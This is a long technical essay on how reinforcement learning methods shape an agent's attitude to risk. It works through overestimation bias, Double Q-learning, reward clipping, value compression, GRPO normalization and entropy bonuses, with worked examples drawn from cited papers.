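An experiment in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolates the maximum as the cause of overestimation. With zero-mean noise added to the next-state values used in training, Q-learning settled on values that were too high. The noise had little effect on SARSA, a related method that averages over the actions its policy would take instead of using the maximum.

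Overestimation is largest when the actions are about equally good. If one action is better than the others by many standard errors, its estimate is nearly always the highest and there is almost no overestimation. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on overestimation when the actions are equally good. The bound grows with the noise in the payoffs and the number of actions, and shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of tries per action. The paper also points out that overestimation changes the agent's choices only if it is uneven. If every value were too high by 20, the agent would make the same choices.

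### A gambler at the roulette table

In a task with many steps, the learner uses an inflated value to update the values of earlier states, which inflates them too. Rawat traces the analysis of this feedback to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette to show how much Q-learning can overestimate values. The agent can place any of 170 $1 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave the table for a payoff of $0. Every bet returns the agent to the same table, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The best policy is to leave. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent acting on these values would keep betting forever.

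By this stage, the estimated values are so close together that taking the maximum can hardly be adding new error. Most of the error must date from early in training, when a few lucky wins of up to $36 raised the maximum, which all the bets share through the next state. Van Hasselt's step size was 1/n after n updates, and each target passes on 95% of the inherited error. Direct calculation shows that the error then shrinks roughly as n^(−0.05), so 56% of it remains after 100,000 updates. With larger step sizes, the bets were still valued at about $9.60. The error changes the agent's choice because walking away has no next state, so its value isn't inflated.

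### The two-state example

A smaller example from Sutton and Barto's textbook shows both errors. The agent starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left gives no reward and leads to state B, where each of eight actions ends the episode with a normally distributed reward of mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left therefore yields −0.1 on average, so the agent should go right. With ε = 0.1, random exploration still takes it left 5% of the time.

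Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right. After 500 episodes, it still went left nearly twice as often as the optimal 5%, averaged over 100,000 runs in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022). *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (Zhu and Rigotti, 2021) also found that the rate was about 5 percentage points above optimal late in training.

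All the estimates start at zero, so the highest estimate in B can't be negative until the agent has tried all eight actions and formed a negative estimate of each. A learning rate of 0.1 also keeps each estimate fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the agent tried all eight actions equally often, the highest estimate would average −0.1 + 1.42 · 0.23, or about +0.23, and the agent would keep going left.

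The agent doesn't try the actions at B equally, however. It usually picks the one with the highest estimate, and the new rewards tend to bring that estimate down. Estimates that are too low stay low because the agent seldom revisits those actions. Selective sampling therefore reduces overestimation here, which probably explains why the agent eventually goes right in about 90% of episodes.

### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

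Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates and trains them on different experiences. One table picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. The target for updating the first table is

r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

An action overestimated by chance in the first table is no more likely to be overestimated in the second, so its score there is unbiased. In the two-state example, Waltz and Okhrin found that Double Q-learning went left in about 6% of episodes.

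But if the first table picks the wrong action, the second gives an unbiased estimate of that action's value, which is lower than the best action's. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is therefore never too high on average. Its average is exactly right if all actions are equally good, and too low if they differ and the first table sometimes picks an inferior one.

Many newer algorithms go further and take the lower of two estimates. These are actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate their values. Two widely used ones, TD3 and soft actor-critic, use the target

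r + γ · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

where a′ is the actor's next action. (Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for random actions.) The minimum of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, so this target penalizes an action by half the disagreement between its critics.

Direct calculation compares the methods when every estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 10:

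| Method | Eight levers worth 50 each | One lever worth 50, one worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the best lever | 50 | 50 |
| Maximum of one set of estimates | 64.2 | 52.0 |
| Double estimate | 50 | 47.6 |
| Minimum of two critics, for a lever worth 50 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

The last row assumes that the actor chose the lever independently of these particular estimates. Taking the minimum subtracts 5.6, or 0.56 standard errors, from the lever's value. The resulting caution is about poorly estimated actions rather than variable payoffs. After 10,000 tries of the coin flip, the standard error is 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.28. An agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.75 would still subtract 16.7, however accurately it had estimated the odds.

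### What recent measurements show

In large networks the two estimates are rarely independent. Double DQN, the usual version of Double Q-learning for neural networks, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second, so the two share most of their errors. Rawat reports that Double DQN reduced overestimation by a factor of three to five compared with DQN on 49 Atari games. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns it went on to achieve, and found that it still overestimated in 56 of 57 games.

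They then trained two sets of estimates that share most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games, and the agent outperformed Double DQN in 47. Two fully separate networks reduced overestimation further and often underestimated, but they scored lower overall than the shared version. In a test on 11 games, also giving each separate network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and made performance much worse. Reducing overestimation therefore does not always improve performance.

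These are averages over all the states and actions an agent encounters. As Döring and colleagues' point about uneven errors implies, a high average doesn't show that an agent favours risky actions. Nagarajan and colleagues did not measure whether the values of noisier actions were inflated more.

Taking the minimum of two critics can make value estimates too high or too low. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TD3, which uses this minimum, as still overestimating values. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) cites studies in which the minimum made values too low, and replaces it with a mixture of the minimum and the maximum. Both can be right, because the direction of the error depends on how much the critics disagree and how strongly the actor exploits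 their errors.

If the critics are too pessimistic, the agent may also collect worse data. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, trained soft actor-critic agents on simulated control tasks with actors as small as 1% of the usual size. The small actors scored lower, varied their actions less, and had critics that gave lower values. A full-sized actor trained on data that a small one had collected also did worse. This looks like the hot stove effect inside a network, where low value estimates keep the agent away from the experience that would correct them.

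The low values alone are weak evidence of underestimation, because Mastikhina and colleagues compared them with a full-sized agent's values, not with the returns the small actors earned. A worse policy earns less, so a correct critic would also give it lower values. Their intervention is stronger evidence, because replacing the minimum of the two critics with the mean or the maximum often restored much of the lost performance. On some tasks, the small actor then beat the standard full-sized agent.

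### Which error wins?

Selective sampling matters most when an agent compares a noisy option directly with a well-known safe one, acts on its estimates immediately, and explores little. Overestimation matters most when a choice leads to states with many similar actions, and when the agent updates its estimates without acting on them. Van Hasselt's roulette agent is an extreme case of overestimation. It updated every bet equally often, even after a bad run, so nothing counteracted the upward error.

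Reward noise also matters. Zhu and Rigotti tested agents in a small grid world where each step gave a random reward averaging −1, and varied only the range of the rewards. With rewards between −12 and 10, Q-learning earned less than Double Q-learning. With rewards between −2 and 0, the difference was small. In a second task with fixed rewards, Double Q-learning had no advantage, and it did much worse when exploration decreased over time.

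Neither Q-learning's update nor Double Q-learning's is best everywhere, even within one task. Döring and colleagues describe an agent that can go left to a set of noisy levers with a positive mean, or right to a set with a negative mean. If the right-hand levers are much noisier or more numerous, Q-learning can overrate them and go right. Double Q-learning can underrate the left-hand levers and reject them. Their algorithm learns a distribution of returns for each action and shifts from Q-learning's update towards Double Q-learning's where the distribution is relatively wide. It uses information about variance to estimate the means more accurately, and still maximizes the average.

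More data shrinks both errors if every option is sampled more. With 100 times as much data, each error is a tenth as large. Trying each lever 2,500 times instead of 25 makes the room of coin flips appear to be worth 51.4 instead of 64.2, and multiplying all of Denrell's sample sizes by 100 cuts the bias from 0.141 to 0.014.

The data has to be balanced, because a thousand more rounds of taking a sure 40 teach an agent nothing about the coin flip, so an experimenter can test for selective sampling by forcing the agent to try every option. The learning rate must also fall over time, so that the estimates settle. Van Hasselt proves that Double Q-learning, like Q-learning, converges to the correct values under these conditions if the agent stores its values in a table. With neural networks there is no such guarantee, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

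## What do reward clipping and value rescaling do to risk taking?

Engineers often change the size of an agent's rewards to keep training stable. If the change shrinks large rewards more than small ones, the agent becomes cautious about gains, even though it still maximizes an average and nobody intended to change its attitude to risk. More data reduces estimation errors, but it does not remove this effect.

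### Why DQN clipped its rewards

The 2015 DQN agent learned to play many Atari games with the same training settings, although the games score very differently. A reward in Pong is never larger than 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that updates to the lower layers of a neural network grow with the square of the values it is learning, so doubling every reward quadruples those updates. A step size that suits Pong is therefore far too large for Ms. Pac-Man. When the researchers trained a DQN-type agent on 57 games with raw rewards, the typical size of its updates varied between games by a factor of more than a million.

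DQN therefore replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games at once. The standard version of this agent reached a median of about 60% of human performance with clipping and close to 0% without it.

### The coin flip after clipping

Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] turns a coin flip between 0 and 100 into a flip between 0 and 1, which is worth 0.5 on average. A sure reward of 1 is still worth 1, so the agent takes it over a gamble that is actually worth 50 on average. For losses, a flip between 0 and −100 becomes worth −0.5, while a sure loss of 1 is still worth −1. The agent therefore gambles, accepting an average loss of 50 to avoid a certain loss of 1.

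Like clipping, the curvature of prospect theory's value function produces caution over gains and risk seeking over losses, but the effect is milder. Neither clipping nor curvature requires loss aversion to produce this pattern. The clipped agent values an even chance of winning or losing 100 at zero, the same as refusing the gamble. It gives the same value to an even chance of winning 100 or losing 1, and to an even chance of winning 1 or losing 100.

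When rewards are clipped at 1, only the probabilities matter among payoffs of 1 or more, so the agent prefers a 51% chance of 1 to a 50% chance of 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that clipping makes an agent optimize how often it is rewarded instead of how much.

Clipping applies to each step's reward, not to the whole return, so the agent's caution also depends on how rewards are spread over time. If heads gives a reward of 100 in one step, the flip is worth 0.5 to the agent. If heads gives a reward of 1 on each of the next 100 steps, clipping changes nothing, and without discounting the flip is worth 50. An experimenter who tested only rewards spread out in this way would conclude that the agent was risk-neutral.

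### What changed when the clipping came off

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a simplified game of bowling that has only one throw. The reward is the number of pins hit, and clipping makes one pin count as much as ten. Suppose a careful throw always hits one pin, while a bolder one hits all ten 80% of the time and otherwise misses. The bolder throw averages eight pins, but its expected clipped reward is 0.8, compared with 1 for the careful throw, so the agent chooses the careful throw.

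Rainbow, a strong DQN variant that clips its rewards, averaged 30 points in Atari's Bowling, fewer than the 35 from random play. Pohlen and colleagues' agent learned from raw rewards and averaged 216, against 161 for an average human. It also learned from human demonstrations, so clipping may explain only part of the gap. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. It adds that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many other Atari games.

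Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping without losing stable training. Their method, PopArt, rescales each learning target with a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ:

normalized target = (target − μ) / σ

Whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. This rescaling does not make the agent risk-averse or risk-seeking, because it preserves the average payoff. With μ = 50 and σ = 50, the coin flip's payoffs of 0 and 100 points become −1 and 1. Their average is 0, which converts back to 50 points.

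With PopArt and raw rewards, the agent's play changed visibly in some games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards had valued ghosts no more than pellets, but the PopArt agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent went straight for the mothership, which is worth many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the clipped agent's strategy safer, and it scored more in the long run. They suggest that the PopArt agent scored less partly because its discount factor of 0.99 gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

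The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4 percentage points, but the mean difference was 34, because scores changed enormously in a few games. These results show that clipping changes what an agent pursues, but they are weaker evidence about risk because the experiment offered no choices between sure and uncertain payoffs. Atari agents may also be cautious because most researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, which Pohlen and colleagues point out is enough to make it risk-averse.

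### Compressing values instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues leave the rewards alone and compress the action values with the function

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + ε·z

where ε is 0.01 and has nothing to do with the exploration rate. This turns 100 into 10.05 and 10,000 into 199. The network learns a compressed value Q̃. Each update expands the next state's value with the inverse function h⁻¹, adds the reward, and compresses the sum:

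Q̃(s, a) = average of h( r + γ · max h⁻¹(Q̃(s′, a′)) )

In an ablation on six games, the agent did significantly worse with the ordinary Bellman equation. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression of this kind became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, and the leading agent, Agent57, used it.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same in a deterministic environment. The proof does not cover environments with random outcomes. Suppose the network has learned the compressed version of the correct values, h(Q*). The left-hand side of the equation is then h(Q*), which is h applied to the average of r + γ · max Q*. On the right-hand side, h⁻¹ undoes h and leaves the average of h(r + γ · max Q*). The two sides are equal if only one outcome is possible. If there are several, they generally differ,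 because h is curved and so applying it before averaging gives a different result from applying it afterwards.

For the coin flip, the compressed payoffs are 10.05 and 0. Their average is 5.02, and h⁻¹(5.02) is 31.6, so the agent would take a sure 35 over a flip that pays 50 on average. For a flip between −100 and 0, the value is −31.6, so the agent would rather gamble than lose a sure 35. It accepts a 50/50 gamble between gaining G and losing L whenever G exceeds L, so it has no loss aversion.

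Direct calculation shows how this caution changes with the stakes:

| Prize for heads | Value of the flip | Share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 46% |
| 100 | 31.6 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 3,847 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | about 481,000 | 48% |

The agent is nearly risk-neutral when stakes are small or very large, and most cautious in between. The rescaling function h is almost linear at small stakes, and its linear term ε·z dominates at very large ones. The agent's caution at stakes of 100 would therefore be a poor guide to its caution at stakes of a million.

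The agent's caution also depends on the reward still to come. If a sure 200 follows the coin flip, with no discounting, the whole sequence is worth 248.1. The flip then contributes 48.1, compared with 31.6 on its own. An asymmetric learner would value the flip the same in both cases. Splitting a gamble into more stages lowers its value for that learner but not for the compressed agent, because h⁻¹ undoes the compression between stages. The compressed agent values a 25% chance of 100 at 10.6 whether a single draw or two successive flips decide it.

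Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that learning might not converge to h(Q*) in a stochastic environment. Their proof of convergence in such environments requires γ below 1/(0.51 · 100), or about 0.02, but they trained with 0.999. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and training was stable in practice. The distortion has few opportunities to appear in the Atari simulator, which is deterministic unless experimenters add randomness, and would have many more in a stock market or a casino.

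### Clipped prediction errors

The value of 31.6 applies to a network that minimizes squared errors. But DQN also clipped prediction errors to between −1 and 1, and Pohlen and colleagues' agent uses a loss with the same effect. In both agents, errors beyond 1 in either direction cause the same size of update as an error of 1.

In compressed units, the coin flip pays 10.05 or 0. Heads and tails push an estimate of 3, 5 or 8 equally hard in opposite directions. Direct calculation shows that the estimate has no average drift anywhere between 1 and 9.05, which is 2.9 to 84 in raw units. The agent's apparent attitude to the flip could therefore depend on its initial estimate.

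When the odds are uneven, clipping errors moves the estimate towards the likelier outcome. The compressed agent values a 5% chance of 100 at about 0.1 and a 95% chance at about 99, compared with 1.2 and 91.7 if it used squared errors. Clipping thus makes it neglect rare prizes and treat likely ones as nearly certain, much like the functions that flatten large surprises in Shen and colleagues' model.

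### Where the curve enters the equation

Clipping and compression both belong to a family that van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, describe. Starting from the ordinary sum r + γ·v, where v is the next state's value, a designer can bend the reward, as clipping does, or the whole sum, as Pohlen and colleagues do. A third option is to bend only the next state's value, for example with

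g(v) = (v + 1)^γ − 1 for v ≥ 0

which replaces ordinary discounting and shrinks large values more than small ones.

In their example, one action leads to a state worth 1. The other leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p, and otherwise ends the episode. The second action is worth twice as much on average whatever p is, so an agent with ordinary discounting always prefers it. With the bent version at γ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, direct calculation gives 0.41 for the first action and 0.36 for the second, so the agent chooses a sure 1 over a 10% chance of 20.

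Such an agent is cautious only about chance that determines the next state. If the coin flip pays 0 or 100 as an immediate reward and the episode ends, the payoff is not rescaled and the agent values the flip at 50. If the flip leads to a state worth 0 or 100, the agent values it the same as a certain move to a state worth 29.5. Reward clipping, by contrast, affects how an agent treats chance in the immediate reward but not chance that determines the next state.

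### Averaging before compressing

Compression does not make an agent risk-averse or risk-seeking if the agent averages random outcomes in raw units. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) add a constant to each value and store the logarithm of the sum. They note that averaging these logarithms gives too low a value when outcomes are random. With a constant of 1, this averaging would give the coin flip a value of only 9.05.

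Van Seijen and colleagues fix this by splitting each update into two steps. The agent first moves its estimate a small fraction of the way to the new target in raw units. It then moves the stored value towards the logarithm of the result. With a fraction of 0.01, an estimate of 50 becomes 50.5 after heads and 49.5 after tails. The logarithm is almost straight over such a short range, so the estimate settles at 49.75. They prove that their method converges to the correct values even when the environment is random.

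Different versions of DreamerV3 average returns before or after expanding them from a compressed scale. The first version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), compresses returns with sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1). Its critic learns a probability for each of 255 evenly spaced points on the compressed scale, takes the weighted average of the points, and then expands the result. Heads is 4.62 on this scale and tails is 0, so the average is 2.31, which expands to 9.05.

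A 2024 revision expands the points before averaging them. The heads payoff of 100 falls between points at 95.2 and 111.7, and the critic splits its probability between them, as C51 does, so that they average to 100. The critic now values the flip at 50. The first version might still not have behaved as cautiously as its critic's values imply, because its policy learned from imagined sequences of up to 16 steps with returns in raw units. The distortion would matter mainly for random outcomes that are resolved after the imagined sequence ends.

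Direct calculation, with squared errors for Pohlen and colleagues' method, gives these certainty equivalents:

| Method | 5% chance of 100 | Coin flip for 100 | 95% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| First DreamerV3 critic | 0.26 | 9.05 | 79.2 |
| Pohlen and colleagues' compression | 1.2 | 31.6 | 91.7 |
| PopArt, or revised DreamerV3 critic | 5 | 50 | 95 |

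### A divisor that depends on the outcome

PopArt is neutral because it divides every outcome of a gamble by the same number. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, does not always do this. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

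Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to report the probability of a chance event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the outcome, so choosing a report means choosing a gamble. If the true probability is 60%, a report of 60% earns −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it doesn't, which averages −0.67. A report of 99% earns −0.01 or −4.61, which averages −1.85.

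Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and half the answers in a group report 60% while the other half report 70%. The higher report gets 0.15 more reward if the event happens and 0.29 less if it doesn't, so on average it does slightly worse. But all the answers in a group face the same outcome, and GRPO divides their rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards, which makes both gaps equal to 2. The higher report is now ahead by 2 in 60% of cases and behind by 2 in 40%, so training reinforces it. As with clipping, training favours the report that scores higher more often, regardless of the margin.

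In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove the reports to 99% for every event with a true probability above one half, and to 1% for the others. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene experiments. Its reported probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with 4 or less when they removed the division or used other standard methods.

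They call this overconfidence, and they did not test the model on ordinary gambles. But the trained model chose reports whose rewards had a lower average and a wider spread, as a risk-seeking agent would. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents without the division, shows that the division can also flatten the reported probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

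## Do entropy bonuses and random exploration make an agent bolder or more careful?

Many training methods reward an agent for choosing actions at random, in addition to its task rewards, so that it keeps exploring. This bonus leaves the agent neutral towards a simple gamble such as the coin flip. But it also makes the agent favour situations with many good options, so it can push the agent towards either the risky or the safe choice, depending on which leads to more of them. A closely related method, which treats control as probabilistic inference, makes the agent seek risk.

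### The entropy bonus and the soft value

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. If π(a) is the probability of action a, then

H = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a)

An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0, and one that picks evenly among four actions has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Entropy regularization adds this quantity to the reward at every step, weighted by a temperature T:

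objective = average of the sum of [ r + T·H ]

In a single state, the agent therefore chooses its probabilities to maximize the average of Q(a) − T·ln π(a). At the best choice, this expression has the same value V for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some probability from one action to another. Solving for π(a) gives e^((Q(a) − V)/T), and since the probabilities must add up to 1,

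V = T · ln Σ e^(Q(a)/T)

This is the soft value of the state. At low temperatures it is close to the highest Q(a), and at higher ones the other actions add to it. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · V(s′) ]

The exponentials apply only to the agent's own actions. The agent takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes, so if the game ends after the coin flip, the flip has a Q-value of 50 at every temperature.

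### Temperature and consistency

Suppose the agent chooses between the flip and a sure payment, and the game then ends. The probability of choosing the flip is 1/(1 + e^(−(50 − sure payment)/T)), which gives these figures:

| Temperature | Flip chosen over a sure 40 | Over a sure 50 | Over a sure 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 50 | 55% | 50% | 45% |

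The agent switches at 50 in every row, so its certainty equivalent is always the mean. A high temperature makes it reject favourable gambles and accept unfavourable ones more often. An experimenter might therefore call the agent timid after offering it only favourable gambles, or reckless after offering it only unfavourable ones.

The formula is the softmax rule of the loss-aversion model, with choice sensitivity β = 1/T. For a 50/50 gamble between gaining G and losing L, the agent is indifferent when G equals L. A correct fit would therefore give λ = 1 at any temperature, and the temperature would affect only β.

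### A preference for open options

If a state offers n equally good actions, its soft value is their common value plus T·ln n. For four actions at T = 10, the bonus is 13.9. This bonus looks like boldness if the risky choice leads to those actions, and like caution if the safe choice does.

Suppose heads leads to a room with four levers that each pay 100, and tails to a room with four levers that each pay 0. At T = 10 the flip is now worth 63.9, so the agent prefers it to a sure 60 that ends the game. If instead the flip ends the game and the safe choice leads to a room with four levers that each pay 40, the same agent at the same temperature values the safe choice at 53.9 and prefers it to the flip, which has a mean of 50.

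An entropy bonus can make an agent look loss-averse when a menu has more options for refusing a gamble than for accepting it. If an experimenter offers one button for accepting a 50/50 mixed gamble and three for refusing it, the agent is as likely to refuse as to accept when the gamble's expected value is T·ln 3, or 11.0 at T = 10. With a possible loss of 10, this takes a gain of 32, which looks like a λ of 3.2. With a possible loss of 100, it takes a gain of 122, for a λ of 1.2. The apparent loss aversion fades as the stakes grow because the bonus from the two extra buttons stays the same size.

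The bonus also accumulates over time. Having four equally good actions at every step adds T·ln 4/(1 − γ) to the value of continuing, which is 139 at T = 10 and γ = 0.9. So an agent has an extra reason to refuse a gamble that could end its run.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how a preference for keeping options open can lead an agent to a worse result. In the paper's example, an action is a number between −1 and 1, and the agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, it earns 1 for any number between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for any other. On the bad branch, it earns −1 for every number. An agent with no preference for open options takes the good branch and earns 1.

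At T = 1, the bad branch has the higher soft value. A continuous action chosen uniformly from an interval of width w has entropy ln w, so the good branch is worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 and the bad one −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. Discounting at 0.99 gives the −0.603 and −0.304 that Zhang and colleagues report. In their experiments, soft actor-critic, which uses an entropy bonus, learned a policy centred on the bad branch. PPO, a common policy-gradient method that they ran without the bonus, learned to take the good branch.

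The agent avoids the good branch because it would have to act precisely there, though an observer might think it was avoiding the −20 penalty. On that branch, the ideal soft policy would land outside the narrow interval only about once in 150 million attempts, and changing the penalty to −2,000 would barely affect the comparison. Direct calculation shows that the agent prefers the good branch again once T falls below 0.87.

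Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At a critical moment in the vehicle task, its values favoured an action that took the vehicle further off course, while values learned from the same experience without the entropy bonus favoured steering back to the track. Using the second set of values wherever the two disagreed strongly mostly corrected the agent's behaviour in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, which is good evidence that the bonus caused the failures.

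In other tasks the entropy bonus helped. A simulated hopping robot trained with soft actor-critic leaned forward. This looked risky and had a lower plain value at that stage of training, but it led to higher rewards later. Soft actor-critic also beat PPO at getting around a wall and at balancing a two-link arm.

### When the agent treats luck as a choice

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the entropy bonus by treating each step of a run as either "optimal" or not, with a probability of being optimal proportional to e^(r/T). If the environment is deterministic, the soft policy described above gives the probability of each action, given that every step was optimal.

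If the environment involves chance, the calculation exponentiates over chance outcomes as well as actions. Without discounting,

Q(s, a) = r + T · ln( average of e^(V(s′)/T) )

For the coin flip at T = 50, this is 50 · ln(0.5·e² + 0.5) = 71.7, so the agent would turn down a sure 70. This is the exponential-utility objective with k = −1/T, and the negative sign makes the agent risk-seeking. Direct calculation gives these certainty equivalents:

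| Method | 5% chance of 100 | Coin flip for 100 | 95% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, any T | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| Inference, T = 100 | 8.2 | 62.0 | 96.8 |
| Inference, T = 50 | 13.9 | 71.7 | 97.8 |
| Inference, T = 10 | 70.1 | 93.1 | 99.5 |

Lowering the temperature T makes this agent more risk-seeking. As T approaches zero, it values every gamble at its best possible payoff, whereas the agent with the ordinary entropy bonus simply maximizes the average payoff. At T = 50, it values a gamble that wins 1,000 with probability 0.1% and otherwise loses 1,000 at about +655, even though the average payoff is −998.

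Levine explains that the calculation lets the agent influence its luck. Knowing that a run was optimal is evidence about the agent's actions and also about how the coin landed. At T = 50, the probability of heads given success is 88%, and the agent plans as if this were the real chance. The calculation subtracts a penalty for departing from the true odds, equal to T times the relative entropy, a measure of how far the two sets of odds differ. With 88% heads, the average payoff is 88.1 and the penalty is 16.4, which leaves 71.7. An agent that could influence its luck would use that power to remove unlikely disasters from its plans, but a real agent does not have it.

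Levine solves this with variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one. He requires the approximation to keep the environment's true probabilities, so only the agent's action probabilities can vary. The environment's probabilities then cancel out of the objective, leaving the reward plus the entropy of the actions. This objective is a lower bound on the old one, and under it the agent again averages over chance outcomes, so it values the flip at 50.

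Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, find this repair an unsatisfying justification for the entropy bonus. They show that the original quantity is roughly the average return plus a term for the return's variance. They argue that if one has to maximize a lower bound to avoid seeking risk, the original quantity was probably the wrong goal.

Theorists still study the risk-seeking version. In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) let the agent optimize the environment's transition probabilities along with its policy, and derive exact solutions for very long runs. They note that in many practical problems an agent can control only its policy. Both versions are called "entropy-regularized", so one has to check how an agent averages over next states before predicting its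 attitude to risk.

### Protection against a changed environment

Researchers had long suspected that agents trained with an entropy bonus cope better when their environment changes. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove a version of this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They show that the entropy objective equals the agent's average reward under the worst changes an adversary can make to the rewards within a certain budget.

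One of their examples has two levers with rewards of 2 and 1. At T = 1, the soft agent pulls the better lever 73% of the time and averages 1.73, while an agent that always pulls it gets 2. An adversary can then reduce the rewards by d₁ and d₂, where a negative reduction is an increase, as long as ln(e^d₁ + e^d₂) is at most 1. By direct calculation, the adversary can push the agent that always pulls the better lever down to 1.00 by reducing that lever's reward as much as possible. The soft agent still gets 1.31, because the adversary has to spread its reductions over both levers.

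This caution concerns a mistaken reward function rather than a gamble with known odds. The soft agent gives up some average reward for protection against the adversary but still values the coin flip at 50.

The result for changed dynamics is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on worst-case performance, but only for an agent trained on a different, "pessimistic" reward. This reward includes the logarithm of the original reward, which must be positive, and a bonus for states where the next state is hard to predict. The logarithm by itself favours caution, as other ways of compressing rewards do, but the bonus works against caution by rewarding unpredictability.

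Their experiments used ordinary rewards. In a task where a simulated robot pushes a puck to a goal, the soft agent learned many routes, and some still worked when the researchers added an obstacle. An agent trained without the bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. In a peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the worst way to move the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time after small shifts, but only the soft agent coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. In the puck task, only the agent with the largest entropy weight withstood large mid-run disturbances. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, also found that entropy-regularized policies were robust to noisy observations in chaotic systems.

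Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this protection has limits. No bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can equal the worst-case loss from changed dynamics. The proof uses a task in which every step gives the same reward. Changing the dynamics of this task does not affect the return, so the correct adjustment is zero, but the entropy bonus is generally not zero.

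They also prove that an entropy bonus can worsen CVaR by any amount. The bonus rewards variety in the agent's actions regardless of how much the outcomes vary. Suppose an agent can take a sure 51 or enter a room with four levers, each paying 0 or 100 with equal probability. An agent without the bonus takes the 51. At T = 10, the room has a soft value of 63.9, so an agent with the bonus enters it 78% of the time and gets 0 in 39% of runs. Its CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0 instead of 51. If the levers pay −1,000 or 1,100 instead, their mean is still 50 and the agent enters just as often, but its CVaR falls to −1,000.

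Ashlag and colleagues mainly study a different bonus, which rewards visiting a wide range of states. In a maze where they added large walls after training, agents with this state bonus succeeded more often than agents with only the action bonus. With small scattered obstacles, the action bonus worked slightly better. The state bonus can backfire if the algorithm estimates it from too few runs. With a single run, the agent can score well by always taking the longest path to the goal, which visits many states but leaves it with only one route.

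### Why some explorers keep away from the cliff

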